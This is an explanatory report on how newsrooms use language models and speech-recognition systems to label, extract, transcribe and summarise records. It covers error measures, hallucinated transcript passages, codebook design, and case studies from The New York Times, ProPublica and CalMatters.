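# Reliability of Language Models as Measuring Instruments in Investigative Journalism

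## Uses of language models in accountability reporting and what reliability means

Accountability reporting is journalism that examines how powerful people and institutions behave. Much of it depends on records too numerous for a newsroom to read, such as police reports, court files, leaked recordings and years of a politician's posts. Newsrooms now give such material to language models, systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to an instruction. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Some of the resulting stories make claims about named people. Whether such a claim is justified depends on how often the model errs, in which direction, and exactly what the journalist wrote.

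### What a model does with a document

The simplest use is labelling. A reporter starts with a spreadsheet that has one item in each row, such as a post or a police narrative. The reporter then writes an instruction, called a prompt, to define a category and ask the model whether an item belongs to it. A short program sends the prompt to the model once for every row and puts each answer in a new column. *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (2026), a guide from Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), compares this to having an intern read every row and type in a category. The Washington Post used this method to count Elon Musk's posts about race. A local paper could use it to find police reports that describe a pursuit and chart them over time.

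Extraction follows the same loop, but the model returns a piece of the document, such as a date or a quotation, instead of a category. In summarisation, it returns a shorter text. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes Cheatsheet, a tool that performs these operations in what looks like an ordinary spreadsheet. Reporters upload a dataset and pick a tested workflow, called a recipe. They can also chain recipes, for instance to extract the text from posts about protests in Turkey and then translate it. The interface marks every generated column as something to verify. Checking matters more when recipes are chained, because errors accumulate. If two steps are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, both are right only about 90 percent of the time.

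Semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. Software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the reporter's query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. The New York Times also calls this "vibes-based search" (Jordaan, 2025, *Divining data*). The newspaper needed it to search 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from an election interference group, which came to five million words of transcript. Zach Seward, who directs the newspaper's AI work, explained in Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy* that the group's members had not explicitly announced a plan to spread misinformation, so a search for exact words would have failed. However, semantic search only ranks passages, so a reporter who stops after the first hundred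 results won't know whether relevant passages ranked lower.

### Keyword search and trained classifiers

Keyword search is weak because somebody has to guess in advance which words the relevant documents contain. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how many of the relevant documents such searches find. Their collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information. For each request, paralegals searched and revised the search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved material where they expected relevant documents, and the lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they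 came from. On average, across the 40 requests they scored, 79 percent of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches had found only 20 percent of the relevant documents. The 20 percent figure is an upper bound because the samples covered only part of the collection.

The lawyers could not tell that documents were missing, because they saw only what the search returned, and most of that was relevant. The search missed documents because people had described the same event in different words. One search used the word "accident", as critics of the event had, but those involved in it, and perhaps to blame, had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". This matters to reporters because a keyword search can miss the documents written by the people they are investigating.

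To train a classifier, people label a set of examples by hand. A program then works out which features go with which label, so nobody has to guess the features, and applies what it has learned to the rest. The standard example is The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's investigation of doctors who sexually abused patients, published in 2016. According to the paper's *The team behind this project*, the reporter Danny Robbins had found about 70 such cases in the orders of Georgia's medical board, and in about two-thirds of them the doctor had kept or regained a licence. The paper asked regulators in every state for data on disciplined doctors, and nearly all replied that they kept none. Its data team therefore wrote about 50 programs to copy disciplinary documents from the regulators' websites, and collected more than 100,000.

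The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's team read a few thousand documents and realized it would never finish. It then built a classifier that used keywords to estimate the probability that each case involved sexual misconduct, and reporters read all the documents in the more than 6,000 cases that remained. The newspaper identified more than 2,400 doctors, though its award entry, published by the Online News Association, gives a total of more than 3,100. The project still took a lot of labour. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2016) counted 44 people with a role in it and quoted a ProPublica developer who knew of only a handful of people in newsrooms doing such work.

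In *Beyond the Hype*, written for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Jonathan Stray, a computational journalist then at Columbia University, found only a dozen or so successes of this sort and explained why there were so few. Custom code was expensive, and a newsroom might use it only once, since there was no second set of 100,000 disciplinary reports to run it on. The language methods of the time needed hundreds of thousands of training examples and could not summarise legal documents. Stray also objected that nobody can publicly accuse a person based on a model that is right 95 percent of the time, so people have to check the output by hand, which reduces the savings.

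Language models have dealt with much of this. *What we'll do*, the opening of palewi.re's course for journalists, explains that a prompt with a description and a few examples replaces the training set. Summaries are now routine enough that The Wall Street Journal used an internal model to condense thousands of public documents on floods in Texas, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. The objection about accuracy still stands, and it is stronger than it looks, because models that are all "right 95 percent of the time" can behave very differently from one another.

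### Measuring error on 100 documents

Take an invented case. A newsroom has 100 disciplinary orders, ten of which concern sexual misconduct, and a model flags those that seem to.

| | Concerns misconduct | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Model does not flag it | 2 | 87 | 89 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the model's label matches the human label, here 8 + 87 of 100, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, 8 of 11, or 73 percent. Recall is the share of items in the category that the model flags, 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of items outside the category that the model flags, 3 of 90, or just over 3 percent. The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the category, 10 of 100, or 10 percent.

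So a model with Stray's 95 percent accuracy has produced a list of eleven orders, three of which do not belong there. A program that always answered "no" would be 90 percent accurate without finding any relevant orders.

A low base rate makes a model's flags less reliable than most people expect. Suppose the newsroom runs the same model, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, on 1,000 orders of which only 20 concern misconduct. The model finds 16 of them and also flags about 33 of the other 980. Two-thirds of its 49 flags are now wrong, yet its accuracy has risen to 96 percent because the collection contains more easy negatives. An accuracy figure from one collection is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the flags in another.

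All these measures treat the human label as the truth. IRE defends that choice by arguing that readers trust the newsroom's own judgement, so the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with the reporter. But Blair and Maron cite experiments in which different indexers assigned different subject terms to the same document, and the same indexer chose different terms on a second occasion. Inter-coder agreement measures how far independent human coders give the same labels. It is usually corrected for chance, because two coders who each answered "no" to a random nine items in ten would agree on 82 of every 100 items on average.

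### Three kinds of published claim

A newsroom can use the same column of labels to support different kinds of published statements. The labels may direct a reporter to a document, which the reporter then reads. They may provide a count or a trend across a corpus (the whole collection under study) that nobody has read in full. Or they may support a characterisation of a person or a text.

When a model is used as a pointer, the published fact comes from the document itself, so this use can tolerate some errors. The Times, for example, had a list of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax break in Puerto Rico. Software searched the web for every name, and a model checked the results for markers that interested the reporter. Digiday reports that the output was not entirely accurate, but it sorted the names into better and worse prospects for the reporter to call, and a false alarm meant only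 an unnecessary phone call. The Times applied the same reasoning to the Epstein Files Engine, which it built to answer reporters' questions about the Justice Department's release. George Zornick of the Guardian takes a similar view. He told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that AI can overstate a person's connection to Jeffrey Epstein and should serve only as a starting point.

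A model used as a pointer needs high recall, because checking the documents it flags will not reveal the relevant ones it missed. The lawyers in 1985 overlooked this. The problem becomes serious when a reporter moves from "this email shows a meeting" to "the files show no other meeting", because the second claim depends on the model having flagged every document that mentions a meeting.

A count is different because no single document contains it. The Times collected 525,000 images to study how Grok, Musk's chatbot, had flooded X with sexualised deepfakes, and reported that at least 41 percent of posts likely contained sexualised imagery of women. That figure came from two computer vision models, which label images in the same way that a language model labels text. According to the Online News Association's *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the paper trains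 its reporters to treat model outputs as "leads, not facts" and to check every finding against the primary evidence. That rule works when a model points to a particular piece of evidence, but a reporter could confirm a percentage directly only by looking at every image.

Individual mistakes matter less in a count, provided they offset one another. In the table, the model mislabels five orders, but its count is 11 when the true count is 10, because three false alarms nearly cancel two misses. In the collection of 1,000, its count is 49 when the true count is 20. The newsroom therefore needs to know the size of both kinds of error, which it can estimate with an evaluation set, a random sample that people label and then compare with the model's output. IRE recommends at least several dozen items, ideally a few hundred, and asks newsrooms to publish the accuracy rate. That is a sensible minimum,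 though accuracy alone does not show whether the count is too high or too low. A trend or comparison also requires the errors to stay steady. If a model misses more of one party's insults than the other's, this differential error can create an apparent gap between the parties where none exists.

The Atlanta total is something between a pointer and a count. Reporters had read the cases behind it, so false alarms from the classifier did not inflate it. But it omits any cases the classifier rated too low for anyone to read, and those that regulators had hidden in sanitised orders and private reprimands. Because the total is a minimum, it was sound to report it as "more than 2,400" rather than "2,400".

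The figures in the table cannot show whether a characterisation supports the claim a story bases on it. When the Times scored more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for traits such as rambling, the story depended both on whether the scores matched those a careful human coder would have given and on whether rambling, as defined, is evidence about age and mental fitness. The second condition is a matter of construct validity, which is whether a label measures what the story says it measures. A model could agree with the coders on every passage and the story could still be wrong, because the codebook, the written rules for applying the label, captured a habit of style. Low agreement among the human coders is an early warning of this problem, since it suggests that the trait has no settled meaning.

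### How common these uses are and what limits them

Nobody has yet surveyed investigative reporters on a large scale about using language models. The broadest overview is *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), for which a working group at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation reviewed 44 academic and industry studies covering more than 20 countries and regions. Most of those studies are qualitative or mixed-methods, and many came from single projects, so they are far better evidence of what newsrooms can do with AI than of how many do it. The review also covers satellite imagery and older machine learning, such as a Swiss broadcaster's classifier for fake Instagram followers.

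Surveys of journalists in general give a rough idea of how common AI use is. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* found that 56 percent of a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists used AI at work at least weekly in late 2024. The most common task was transcription or captioning, which 49 percent did with AI at least monthly, while only 22 percent used it that often for story research. Those figures are two years old and probably low by now. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists by the media software company Cision, about a fifth said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier. The Decoder counts a record eight winners and finalists in the 2026 Pulitzer Prizes that disclosed using AI, mainly to search large sets of documents.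 The Associated Press, for example, used a language model on tens of thousands of leaked files about Chinese surveillance technology.

CNTI sorts the obstacles into five groups. The records an investigation needs are often hidden, withheld or badly formatted. Newsrooms come to depend on outside technology companies, which raises questions about confidentiality and influence. Reporters may lack the technical knowledge to use the tools well, and they often cannot trace how a model reached its output. Some investigative teams prefer simpler methods such as decision trees, which divide the data in ways a person can read, and unreliable output has led some newsrooms to give up tools that otherwise performed well. The models work best in English, which is a handicap for much of the world's press. The last obstacle is money, because each investigation is different and a tool built for one rarely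 pays for itself on another.

CNTI concludes from this that AI is viable only for a narrow subset of investigations, those where data is central, automation is feasible and simpler methods would not do as well. This conclusion may be too strict for language models. The review's point about single-use tools relies partly on Stray's research from 2019, when a newsroom had to build and train each classifier. Rewriting a prompt takes far less work, but the work of checking results has not fallen as much. A reporter still has to read every flagged document before accusing anyone, and somebody has to label several hundred items by hand before a count can be published.

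## Turning scans and recordings into text

A language model can label or summarise a record only once the record is text. Much of what reporters obtain is not text, because agencies release scans of paper and leaks arrive as audio or video. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture of a page into characters, and speech recognition turns a recording into a transcript. Every later step uses that text, so a misread name stays wrong in the spreadsheet, the search results and the summary unless somebody checks it against the original page or recording.

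### Scanned pages

Conventional OCR software straightens the image, finds the blocks of text, splits them into lines and matches the shapes in each line to characters. Its mistakes are often easy to spot, since a smudge tends to come out as nonsense. Newer models process the whole page and generate the text piece by piece, producing words likely to fit both the image and the text so far. This makes them far better at handwriting and poor scans. Jordaan quotes Zach Seward of the Times as saying the latest models have taken OCR "to the next level", and Seward's example in Digiday was messy phone photographs of handwritten notes in Arabic. But where the page is illegible, such a model may supply a plausible name or sum that looks no different from the words around it.

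Errors do the most damage in names and figures. Suppose software gets 99 percent of characters right and its errors are independent. A page of 2,000 characters then has about 20 errors, most of which a reader can correct from the context. But a reader can rarely correct a digit this way, and an eight-digit account number will be entirely right only about 92 percent of the time. A missing decimal point can matter just as much. California's legislators may accept gifts worth up to $590 a year from any one source that is not a registered lobbyist, according to CalMatters' *Data Sources & Methodology*. If software drops the decimal point from a gift of $59.00, the gift appears to be worth $5,900, ten times the legal limit.

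Transcribed tables and forms can be wrong even when every character is right, because their meaning depends on position. If the software skips an empty cell, the values after it shift, and an amount ends up beside the wrong donor.

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, tried to digitise disclosure forms with generative AI, which failed to extract reliable structured data. The newsroom went back to PDF Plumber, a free programming library built by a journalist. *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), recounts the case, which CalMatters' chief impact officer, Sisi Wei, described at a GIJN conference in Kuala Lumpur. Many PDFs already contain their text and the coordinates of each character, and PDF Plumber reads these directly. It cannot read a file that is only a picture. Its errors are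 easier for a reporter to notice and correct than a generative model's, because a rule that misplaces a column will do so on every form with that layout, while a generative model may misplace a value on one form in fifty.

Wei's lesson was to use the simplest tool that solves the problem. GIJN's account doesn't give the model or its error rate, so the case is weak evidence about what today's models can do. The case also doesn't contradict Seward, since a model can read all the words on a form and still put some of them in the wrong field. CalMatters has even built a website where people enter data by hand from Form 700, the state's financial disclosure form, to answer questions such as which legislators own Tesla stock.

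A newsroom can measure the error rate in its extracted text by drawing a random sample of pages, having someone type out the names and amounts, and comparing the two versions field by field. If a table includes a printed total, a quicker test is to add up the extracted column and compare the sum with that total.

### Word error in transcripts

Speech recognition software converts short stretches of sound into numbers, and in many current systems a language model then generates the text from them. Researchers score the transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct version.

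The lowest published error rates come from recordings of people reading aloud. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports 1.19 percent on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. Few recordings that interest a reporter sound like that. The error rate of OpenAI's Whisper, a free model that can run on a laptop, varies widely with the material. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured 3.5 percent for the large-v3 version on LibriSpeech, but 31.8 percent on real speech from Malaysia, where a single sentence often moves between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) reports 24 percent for the same version on meetings, even though each participant wore a headset microphone. Many of those errors were dropped fillers and false starts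 that did little harm to the meaning. CalMatters, which transcribes every public hearing of the state legislature, says error rates of 10 or 20 percent are common in many applications.

An average error rate also doesn't show which words are wrong. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that error rates on specialist terms and rare names were generally higher than the overall rates, which mostly reflect ordinary words. A name is often the word that matters most to a reporter, so CalMatters programs the names of legislators and registered lobbyists into its system in advance.

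The average also doesn't show whether a system tends to mishear words or leave them out. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) played 106 English dictations by one speaker to eleven current systems in October and November 2026. In a quiet room, Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate, 7.4 and 7.3 percent. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7 percent and OpenAI's to 8.8 percent, and almost all of the difference was missing words. A second test with 107 speakers confirmed that some systems drop whispered words and others hardly do. Both tests used live dictation, and the same companies may do better on a saved file. Still, omissions are hard to detect because the transcript reads smoothly without the missing words, and people may well lower their voices for the remarks a reporter wants.

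Results are also uneven across languages and accents. On Hindi recordings from 1,103 speakers, Whisper got 26.8 percent of words wrong, compared with 13.2 percent for a model built for Indian languages, according to *Emilia2* (2026). *CoSE-E* (2026) tested speech that mixes two languages. On the four language pairs written in the Latin alphabet, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had error rates of 3 to 6 percent, and a faster version of Whisper had 16 to 62 percent.

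The wrong language setting can damage a transcript as much as a poor model can. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and set each system to expect only English. Gemini's transcription service, Deepgram and the researchers' own installation of Whisper lost the non-English part of 86 to 99 percent of the recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to between 33 and 46 percent.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that, within English, transcription services did worse for speakers of African American English and for people with speech impairments. This creates differential error before any labelling begins. If a newsroom counts how often each council member mentions a subject, members whose speech the software transcribes badly will seem to mention it less often than they do.

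### Invented passages

Koenecke and colleagues drew wide attention to a worse kind of error, in which Whisper added whole sentences that nobody had spoken. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through the model twice, expecting real speech to be transcribed the same way each time and invented text to vary. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers compared the passages that differed with human transcripts and confirmed by manual review that 187 segments, or 1.4 percent, contained invented text. This method would miss any invented text that was identical in both runs, so the true figure may be higher.

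The researchers judged 38 percent of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up names or relationships, or implied a false authority. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript continued with an invented account of the boy killing "a number of people". Invented text was more common in transcripts of people who paused longer, as speakers with aphasia often do.

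Whisper can invent text during pauses because the part that produces the words is a language model. When the audio gives it little information, it produces phrases that were common in its training data. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3 percent of more than 300,000 audio files without speech. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35 percent of the invented text. The researchers attribute such phrases to training on the transcripts of online videos.

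Those results describe a model from 2023, but Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli reports that large-v3 is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 produced text for 61.9 percent of silent clips and 97 percent of music clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of three newer models, including Qwen3-ASR, also produced text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise.

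You can't use these percentages to predict how much of an ordinary interview a model will invent, because the researchers chose audio with nothing to transcribe. For a better guide, Zolkepli searched real recordings for clips whose transcripts had long repetitions, or words where a separate program detected no speech. These signs appeared in 2.9 percent of clips from meetings recorded at a distance, and in 0.4 percent of clips from podcasts and online videos already trimmed to the speech.

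The usual remedy is to run a speech detector first and transcribe only what it marks as speech. When Barański and colleagues added noise to good recordings, one such detector cut the share of transcripts with detectable inventions from 21 to 0.2 percent. But a detector can also discard real speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put the same kind of detector in front of Whisper, the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1 to 51.4 percent. Retraining can involve a similar trade-off. Of the five models Zolkepli compared, the one that invented least also recovered the fewest phrases that people had spoken, though Zolkepli's own retraining both reduced inventions and recovered more spoken phrases.

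Since reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, it makes sense to transcribe an important recording twice, with different systems or settings, and listen to the passages where the transcripts differ. This takes little extra effort, although both systems may miss the same mumbled sentence.

### Who said it

A transcript of several people also needs to show who said each line. Software typically divides the recording where the voice changes, groups stretches that sound alike, and labels them "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. A person or another program then matches the labels to names. Interruptions, similar voices and short replies cause labeling mistakes. Word error rate doesn't include these, so a transcript can have every word right and still attribute half of them to the wrong people.

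Tests of speaker assignment rarely resemble a leaked meeting. In *SoulX-Transcriber* (2026), for example, the "long-form" recordings last five minutes. CalMatters has official video, so it can identify speakers by facial recognition. Human editors then confirm each identification and correct the text. The work takes at least two hours for every hour of video, and the newsroom had processed more than 1,600 hours by the time the database launched in March 2024.

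An invented example shows what this work prevents. At a private meeting, a volunteer asks whether they can throw out a batch of ballots, and the county clerk answers, "We can't throw those out." If the software mishears "can't" as "can", the transcript will read, "We can throw those out." An hour of talk runs to about 10,000 words, so the mistake adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the error rate, but it makes an official who upheld the law appear to propose breaking it. The transcript can create the same false impression even if every word is correct. If the volunteer replies, "I say we throw them out anyway," right after the clerk speaks, the software might attribute that line to the clerk.

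A reporter cannot catch a mistake in a transcript by checking the quotation against that transcript. The reporter has to check it against the recording, playing enough to recognise who is speaking. Text extracted from a scanned document has to be checked against the image of the page.

### Two projects at The New York Times

The leaked Zoom recordings that the Times searched by meaning came from the Election Integrity Network, a group of activists. The paper published its story in late October 2024 and reported more than 400 hours of recordings, though Seward has since said 500. Two reporters with more than 18 years' combined experience covering democracy and elections supplied the topics to look for, and a model extracted passages and sorted them by topic in a spreadsheet. The reporters then checked each flagged quotation against the recording by hand.

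The Times could hardly have taken CalMatters' approach. At two hours of editing per hour of tape, 400 hours would have taken one person about 20 working weeks, and an election was days away. The Times left most of the transcript uncorrected. Even at an error rate of 5 percent, which would be good for a meeting, the transcript's five million words would contain 250,000 errors. The reporters listened to what they quoted, so few of these errors could have reached the story as false quotations. Seward told Jordaan that the paper's tools link each result to the original material so that a reporter can confirm the exact words and the context. But this check doesn't recover remarks that the software garbled or left out, so it could not show that something was never said at the meetings.

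The Times built the "Manosphere Report" to follow podcasts popular with conservative young men. Andrew Deck described the tool in a Nieman Lab story that Willison (2026) quotes. It now covers about 80 shows chosen by reporters, including *The Ben Shapiro Show* and a few liberal programmes such as *MeidasTouch*. The tool downloads, transcribes and summarises each episode when it appears. Once a day it combines the summaries into an overview of shared talking points, which it emails at 8 a.m. Nearly 40 reporters use it, according to the passage quoted in Roblog's *two posts about journalism*.

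In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would release no more of its files on Jeffrey Epstein. Seward said that the report gave a "fast and clear signal" that the decision was going over badly with part of President Trump's base, and that this led directly to coverage. Transcription errors were less dangerous here than in a quotation, because a misheard sentence in one episode could hardly have made dozens of hosts seem angry about the same thing. But an error could easily attribute a guest's opinion to the host, and that opinion goes through two rounds of summary before it appears in the morning email, so a reporter who wants to name the host has to listen to the episode.

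## Defining what the model is asked to label

Once the records are text, the reporter has to turn an editor's question into an instruction that a model can apply thousands of times. An editor might ask whether the mayor has become more hostile to judges, but nobody can answer that row by row. The reporter has to choose what a row is, decide what counts as hostility, and say what to do when a row is hard to judge. Human coders need the same decisions, but they will usually complain if they find a rule absurd, while a model will apply it to every row.

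### Choosing the unit and writing the codebook

The unit is the piece of text that receives one label, such as a post, a paragraph or a whole speech. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) used the post as its unit. In the first four months of 2026, Donald Trump posted 105 times about various legal grievances, 71 times about the 2020 election, 57 times about tariffs and 17 times about healthcare policy. Counting posts is a reasonable way to measure which subjects a president keeps returning to, but it is a poor measure of how much he says about them, because a one-line outburst counts as much as a long policy statement.

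Labels on large units, such as whole speeches, can mislead when the units change in length. Suppose one passage in twenty rambles, and a reporter labels a speech as rambling if any passage in it does. If the passages are independent, a speech of 20 passages will get the label about 64 percent of the time, and a speech of 40 passages about 87 percent. A politician whose speeches get longer will therefore appear to ramble more, even if the share of rambling passages stays the same.

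The codebook then has to define what belongs in the category. In the invented mayor's posts, "Judge Ortiz got this badly wrong" criticises a ruling, while "Judge Ortiz is a crook" attacks a person. A story about hostility probably needs only the personal attacks, so the codebook should give an example of each kind and explain the difference. It also needs rules for reposts of somebody else's insult and for posts about "these judges" that name nobody. The easiest way to find such cases is to read 50 or 100 posts before writing any rules.

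Editors at The New York Times did something similar for Stet, a framework for grading headlines and summaries drafted by AI. Nguyen describes how they turned reactions such as "this doesn't feel right" into explicit criteria. Some were mechanical, such as whether a summary ran past two sentences, while others, such as whether it misrepresented the tone, still called for judgement. Nguyen considers this the most valuable part of the framework. Writing the criteria down shows where coders are likely to disagree.

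Categories can also overlap. In October 2024 the Times sorted the content of Trump's rallies into nine themes, including insults, deceits, digressions and "the hits". *Graphical Trumpian discourse analysis*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, questioned how well human coders would agree on them, since a digression is often also an insult, and a stumble can occur in any kind of passage. If each passage can have only one label, a coder must choose between the two for an insulting digression, and the count of digressions will depend on which label the coder usually chooses. A separate yes-or-no question for each theme avoids this. Where one category is part of another, the newsroom should tell readers so that they don't add the two together, as Michigan Public did when it explained that its posts about tariffs were a subset of those about the economy.

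"The hits" are lines that Trump repeats at every rally, so nobody can recognise one from a single passage. The same is true of repetition within a speech. *CNN Airs Clips of Trump Telling the Same Story Twice* (Wilkens, 2026) describes a rally in Greenville, North Carolina, where Trump told the story of the murderer Willie Horton about a minute into the speech and again less than half an hour later. A model given one passage at a time could not detect the repetition, because each telling is a complete anecdote with nothing odd about it.

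The reporter therefore has to decide how much surrounding text to supply. Neighbouring passages help the model recognise irony and work out what pronouns refer to. But the model may then label a passage for something said in the one before it, so the prompt has to mark which part to judge. The speaker's name is context too, and some researchers remove it in case it sways the label.

### From codebook to column

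*First LLM Classifier* (Welsh and Willis, 2025), a course for journalists on palewi.re, teaches the rest of the procedure. Welsh and Willis prepared it for a conference of data journalists, and Andrew Briz updated it for the 2026 meeting. In its deliberately trivial practice exercise, the model has to return the league for a given sports team. In palewi.re's *Structured responses*, the prompt states the task and lists the permitted answers, and a short program rejects any answer that isn't on the list. Without that check, "MLB" and "Major League Baseball" could end up as two categories in the spreadsheet.

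The list at first had three leagues, none of them for hockey. When the course's program sent the model the Minnesota Wild, a hockey team, the model named the correct league and added a sentence explaining that it was not among the choices. The program stopped with an error. Adding "Other" to the list solved the problem.

That error was useful because it exposed a gap in the codebook. Newsrooms can also use software that forces every answer into a fixed template. palewi.re's *Campaign spending* defines one that sorts the businesses politicians pay with campaign money into restaurants, bars, hotels and "Other". A strict template greatly reduces the work of cleaning up the model's answers. But if it leaves out "Other", the model has to pick one of the remaining categories, and it could label a law firm as a hotel without producing an error message.

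The labels should include "unclear" as well as "Other". A law firm belongs under "Other" because it is clearly none of the three kinds of business. A payee called "The Pines" might be a hotel or a restaurant, and nobody can tell which from the name. If the model has to put both payees under "Other", the count of hotels will be too low and the reporter won't know which rows to look up. An "unclear" label marks those rows. The reporter should still check some of the rows the model didn't mark "unclear", since it may use that label too rarely.

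Examples in the prompt show the model how to apply the definition. The course supplies four, all Los Angeles teams, so the model can't infer the league from the city. One is a hockey team labeled "Other". For a 2023 investigation of Utah's mental health professionals, ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune gave a model cases of sexual misconduct that they had already confirmed and keywords to look for. Two reporters then reviewed each result against licensing records, according to ProPublica's *Using AI Responsibly for Reporting*. Borderline cases make the best examples, because a prompt with only blatant cases may lead the model to miss subtler ones.

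The course also sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. This makes the answers more consistent, but a model that misreads a payee will then tend to repeat the same error. The program resends an item if the answer is invalid. Neither step catches a wrong answer that is on the list.

Sending rows one by one is slow, so First LLM Classifier's *Bulk prompts* puts many names in one prompt and requires a list of answers of the same length. The length check catches a skipped row, but it would miss a list in which the model skipped one row and answered another twice, which would shift every label in between. Asking the model to return each row's identification number with its label guards against that.

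Cheatsheet, the Times's spreadsheet tool, runs this kind of batch for reporters who don't write code. Dylan Freedman, a journalist on the paper's AI team, developed it after the project on leaked election recordings. According to Digiday, the tool sends many queries at once, and reporters choose a model with guidance from the AI team. Digiday reported several dozen users in 2025, and the Times later reported hundreds in an award entry published by the Online News Association.

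Nguyen values the speed because it lets reporters revise a prompt and run it again. They nearly always need to, because the first hundred rows will include cases the codebook doesn't cover. But rewording a prompt can change the result, so a reporter risks revising until the chart looks right. Each revision should fix a mistake the reporter can point to in a particular row. The final test needs rows the reporter didn't use when revising the prompt.

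### ProPublica's analysis of 3,400 science grants

In February 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a database of more than 3,400 grants from the National Science Foundation that he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". Ken Schwencke, an editor at ProPublica, downloaded it and noticed a project on mirror coatings for gravitational wave detectors. Its description also mentioned research opportunities for women and minorities. Schwencke thought a language model could help explain why grants like this one were on the list.

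*How ProPublica Uses AI Responsibly in Its Investigations* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the main part of the prompt. The model filled in three fields for each grant. The first was a short description of why Cruz's list had singled out the grant. For the second, the model looked at which of the database's category columns, such as race or gender, had an entry and tried to infer the reason from the grant's description. The third was a brief quotation from the description to support that explanation.

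ProPublica asked the model what in a grant's description might have caught the committee's attention, not whether the grant was "woke". To judge whether it was "woke", the model would have needed a definition of a word that people mostly use as an insult, and the result would have been little more than the model's opinion. ProPublica's question is narrower, and a reporter can check the answer against the text, though it still involves a guess about the committee's reasoning.

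The first field included the instruction "Leave this blank if it's unclear." ProPublica calls this crucial because models are known to make things up. The risk was greater than usual here because the question assumed that each grant had been singled out for a reason. A model that had to answer would have produced a plausible case against every grant, even when there was no case to make. But in the part of the prompt that Willison reproduces, only the first field has this instruction. The second field told the model to see if it could figure out a reason, which leaves it more room to invent one.

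The third field is the easiest safeguard to copy. A program can check in seconds whether the quoted words occur in the description, and a reporter can go straight to the passage. A match proves that the words are there, but not that they are why the grant was on the list.

ProPublica reporters Agnel Philip and Lisa Song found a $470,000 grant to study how mint plants evolved and spread. As best they could tell, it was included because the application used "diversify" to refer to biodiversity and "female" to describe a young scientist on the team. The description of a device to treat severe bleeding contained "victims", as in gunshot victims, and "trauma". ProPublica's staff confirmed every detail before publication and sought comment from all the people and agencies the story named. Neither Cruz's office nor a spokesperson for the committee's Republicans responded.

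ProPublica reported that Cruz's "dragnet" had swept up many projects that merely acknowledged social inequalities or had nothing to do with the committee's themes. A few dozen confirmed cases would support that claim. To publish a percentage, ProPublica would also have had to define "irrelevant" and decide how to interpret blanks, since the model might leave one because the description contained no reason or because it missed the reason. Philip said the technology was promising for "lead generation", and the reporters used it that way here.

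### What the analyses of Trump's speeches measure

ProPublica's readers could look at the mint grant and judge it for themselves. The Times had a harder problem with Trump's speeches, because readers wanted to know about his mind and the paper's data was on his words. Whether his words are evidence of what is happening in his mind is a question of construct validity.

The Times's first analysis, in October 2024, needed no language model. In *Donald Trump's speeches, increasingly angry and rambling, reignite the question of age*, Baker and Freedman compared Trump's rallies with those of 2016. His average speech had grown from 45 to 82 minutes. He used 13 percent more all-or-nothing terms such as "always" and "never", and swore 69 percent more often. The complexity of his language had stayed roughly the same, at about a fourth-grade level. The Times was right to publish that last result, which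 counts somewhat against a decline.

A clock measures the length of a speech almost perfectly, but a long speech could be evidence of stamina as easily as of lost discipline. Trump argued that his speeches showed stamina, boasting that he spoke for two hours without a teleprompter and complaining that people called him cognitively impaired if he got one word slightly wrong. He called his digressions "the weave" and said they were intentional. Steven Cheung, the campaign's communications director, said Trump had more energy and stamina than anyone in politics.

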